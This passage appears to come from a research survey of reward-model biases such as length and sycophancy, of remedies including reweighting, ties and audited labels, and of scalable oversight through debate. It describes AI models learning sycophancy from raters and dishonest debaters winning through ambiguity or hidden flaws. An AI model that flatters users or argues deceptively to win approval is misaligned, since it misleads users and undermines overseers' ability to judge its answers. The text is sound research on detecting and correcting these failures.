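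A developer can also remove a known bias from the reward model itself. According to Wang and colleagues, Fein and co-authors (2026) found biases towards length, sycophancy and other features in five trained reward models, and used projection to remove those that linear probes could represent. In the linear model, deleting the agreement weight after training leaves the quality weight at its correct value of 1. This is better than hiding the agreement feature during training, which can distort the quality weight.

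### Reweighting the training data against a benchmark

Wang and colleagues' own method, patterning, starts from a benchmark instead of a named feature. They used RM-Bench, which sorts pairs of answers by style. In Hard pairs the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Easy pairs the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted. Their reward models did worst on the Hard pairs.

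The method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original data.
2. Sample many parameter settings near the trained ones that also fit the data well, and record each setting's loss on every training pair and on each part of the benchmark.
3. Compute each training pair's susceptibility, which estimates how a benchmark loss would change if that pair counted for more. The estimate is the negative covariance between the benchmark loss and the pair's loss relative to the average pair.
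4. Find the smallest change in the weights of the training pairs that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, then retrain.

Upweighting a pair favours parameter settings with a low loss on that pair. If those settings also tend to have a low Hard loss, the Hard loss falls too. The covariance between the two losses can therefore predict the effect of retraining.

The method raises the Easy loss on purpose, because a model that stops relying on style loses an unearned advantage on Easy examples. Wang and colleagues tried one version with three targets, one per difficulty level, and another with fifteen, one per difficulty level in each subject. The results below are accuracies averaged over five training runs of a 9-billion-parameter model. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

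| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

The gain on Hard pairs varied widely by subject. With three targets, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% for chat but only from 29.1% to 29.4% for code.

As a side effect, the method also lowered accuracy by 44.1 percentage points on Easy pairs involving safety questions that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, apparently in part because they rewarded length. When the researchers reset the weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on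 Hard pairs remained.

Reweighting can help because these weights apply to recorded votes, so a vote for the longer answer can count for less than a vote for the shorter one. This changes the effective choice probabilities, just as the factor of 0.61 did for agreement. Changing only how common each pair is would not move the limit point of a reward model that can match every choice probability. The method also gave negative weights to 5.3% of pairs in the three-target version and 18.1% in the other, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. Length was only part of the pattern, and a reweighting based on length alone overshot its target and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more.

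Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on NVIDIA's B200 chips. The same weights raised accuracy on Hard pairs for other Gemma 2 models, by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model.

Patterning needs a benchmark with trustworthy labels in which the bias and the correct answer conflict. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test. They did not try the method on sycophancy. To do so, a developer would need some pairs in which the agreeable answer is known to be wrong and others in which it is known to be right.

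Another way to change the data is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers. Wang and colleagues report that Moya and co-authors (2026) proved, in a log-linear model, that adding ties that differ only in an irrelevant feature makes a model rely less on that feature. In the worked example, if half of all pairs were ties that differed in agreement and had evenly split labels, the agreement weight would fall from 0.5 to about 0.22. This remedy requires first establishing that the answers in each added pair are equally good.

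### A small sample of trusted labels

A developer can pay experts to check a small sample of pairs and use their labels to correct a reward model trained on many cheaper labels. Error feedback worked for compressed gradients because the machine had the uncompressed gradient. For a reward model, the expert labels provide a noisy estimate of the correct gradient.

Suppose the developer trains the reward model to its limit point of (1, 0.5), keeps its scores, and uses n audited pairs to fit only a correction to the agreement weight. With error-free audits, the correction tends to −0.5, with a standard error of about 2.25/√n. The standard error is about as large as the original bias of 0.5 at 20 pairs, and falls to 0.23 at 100 and 0.07 at 1,000. A few hundred audited pairs can therefore correct most of a bias that more ordinary labels would leave in place.

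The audit has to include pairs in which one response agrees with the user more than the other does. If only a tenth of all pairs differ this way, a random audit must be ten times as large to include the same number of them, so choosing them deliberately requires fewer audited pairs. The developer also has to suspect already that agreement is biasing the feedback, because correcting a thousand features at once with 1,000 audited pairs would mostly fit noise.

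Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to quantify the value of knowing where feedback is wrong. In this working paper, raters' labels are informative only on a fraction α of prompts, called hard. There they favour the better answer with probability ½ + ε in one possible world and ½ − ε in the other. Let γ be the value lost by acting as if in the wrong world. Gaikwad proves that the worst-case expected loss after n queries is at least

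(γ/4) exp(−nακ), with κ = 4ε artanh(2ε), or about 8ε² for small ε.

He then adds an oracle that identifies the hard prompts and argues that (1/(2αε²)) log(γ/η) queries are enough to reduce the expected loss to η. He concludes that directing queries to hard prompts is sufficient to overcome the barrier.

The two bounds do not show that being told which prompts are hard helps, because the lower bound also applies to learners who already know. For α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and a target of one hundredth of γ, the lower bound is about 790 queries, and the method with the oracle uses up to about 4,600. Both grow as 1/(αε²).

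A deeper problem is that the two worlds may produce identical labels. Suppose answer A is better in the first world and answer B in the second. Raters choose A with probability ½ + ε in the first. In the second they choose B with probability ½ − ε, which means that they again choose A with probability ½ + ε. The oracle's majority vote picks A in both worlds and is wrong in one of them however many labels it uses. The simulation that Gaikwad proposes has exactly this structure, since its two reward functions have opposite signs on hard prompts. (The paper gives no simulation results, and its figures are placeholders.)

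In this two-world setting, one trusted label on a hard prompt is enough to identify the world. Without the oracle, which shows where raters are unreliable, a developer would have to audit 1/α = 20 random prompts on average to find a hard one. The oracle therefore reduces the number of prompts to audit, but it cannot replace the audit.

### Independent raters, assistance and debate

Audits require someone who can recognise the right answer. When nobody can do that reliably, the alternative is to change how people give their judgements.

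The simplest change is to have different people write the prompts and label the answers. This should reduce sycophancy if Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture about users who label answers to their own prompts is right. If 30% of people hold a misconception, about 30% of independent raters will hold it, compared with all the users who state it in their prompts. Independent raters would still favour answers that agree with misconceptions nearly everyone holds, and any preference for a kind tone would remain. As noted earlier, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement on invalid moral claims far more than HH-RLHF crowdworkers did. This is consistent with the conjecture, but the two datasets also differ in their users and answers.

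*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether it would help to give more weight to confident raters, let raters discuss their choices, give them more time, or provide them with AI assistants. These are open questions, and some of the remedies could backfire. For instance, weighting by confidence would increase the bias if raters are most confident about the answers that flatter them. Raters may also ignore an assistant's good advice or follow its bad advice.

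In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers and a person judges the argument. This is one technique for scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily judge alone. Debate is based on the premise that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent can point out the flaw.

According to UK AISI, OpenAI's early human studies of debate found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination in 2020 to deal with ambiguity. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and co-authors published prover-estimator debate, a theoretical protocol for avoiding the hidden-flaw problem in some cases, but the agenda lists it as untested in experiments.

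The judge's biases are another obstacle. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show that simple oversight protocols were effective. It attributes part of that success to human evaluators knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that existing protocols can handle research tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Training for human approval on such tasks removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that debate and similar protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. If ten independent findings each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the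 same doubtful assumption, that chance may be close to 10%.

### When an unknown share of human answers is wrong

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Hilton and Irving, 2025) sets out a way to make debate partly robust to systematic error. In theory, debate is a shortcut for finding the result of a very long hypothetical computation, which consults people at many points, without running all of it. The paper represents the people as a random function H from questions to answers and the computation as M(H). The safety claim is that M(H) is safe. The computation can overcome random errors in H by asking repeatedly, but repetition does not help with systematic errors.

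The proposal assumes that people are wrong on an unknown fraction ε of questions (ε earlier denoted a flip rate). The protocol should check whether errors on some such fraction of questions could reverse the final answer, and report uncertainty if so.

For example, suppose a conclusion follows the majority of 1,000 human answers, which split 560 to 440. If at most 2% of the answers are wrong, correcting them would still leave a majority of at least 540 to 460, so the conclusion stands. If up to 10% are wrong, the true split could be 460 to 540, and the protocol should report uncertainty. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps is much more fragile, because a single wrong answer can invalidate it.

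This assumption is weaker than supposing that human errors average out, and it does not require the developer to know where people are wrong. But it does require an upper limit on how often they are wrong, and in the comments on Irving's post Wei Dai asked how anyone would set it. The limit has to apply to the questions that debates actually produce. People who get 2% of ordinary questions wrong may be wrong more often in a debate, because a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards the questions they get wrong.

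Irving divides the safety of debate into two conditions. The full computation must be safe under every relevant perturbation, and training for debate must produce one of those perturbed computations. Systematic human bias can violate the first condition regardless of how training goes. A better protocol may resist some classes of human error, but the theory does not yet guarantee that real people's errors fall within those classes.
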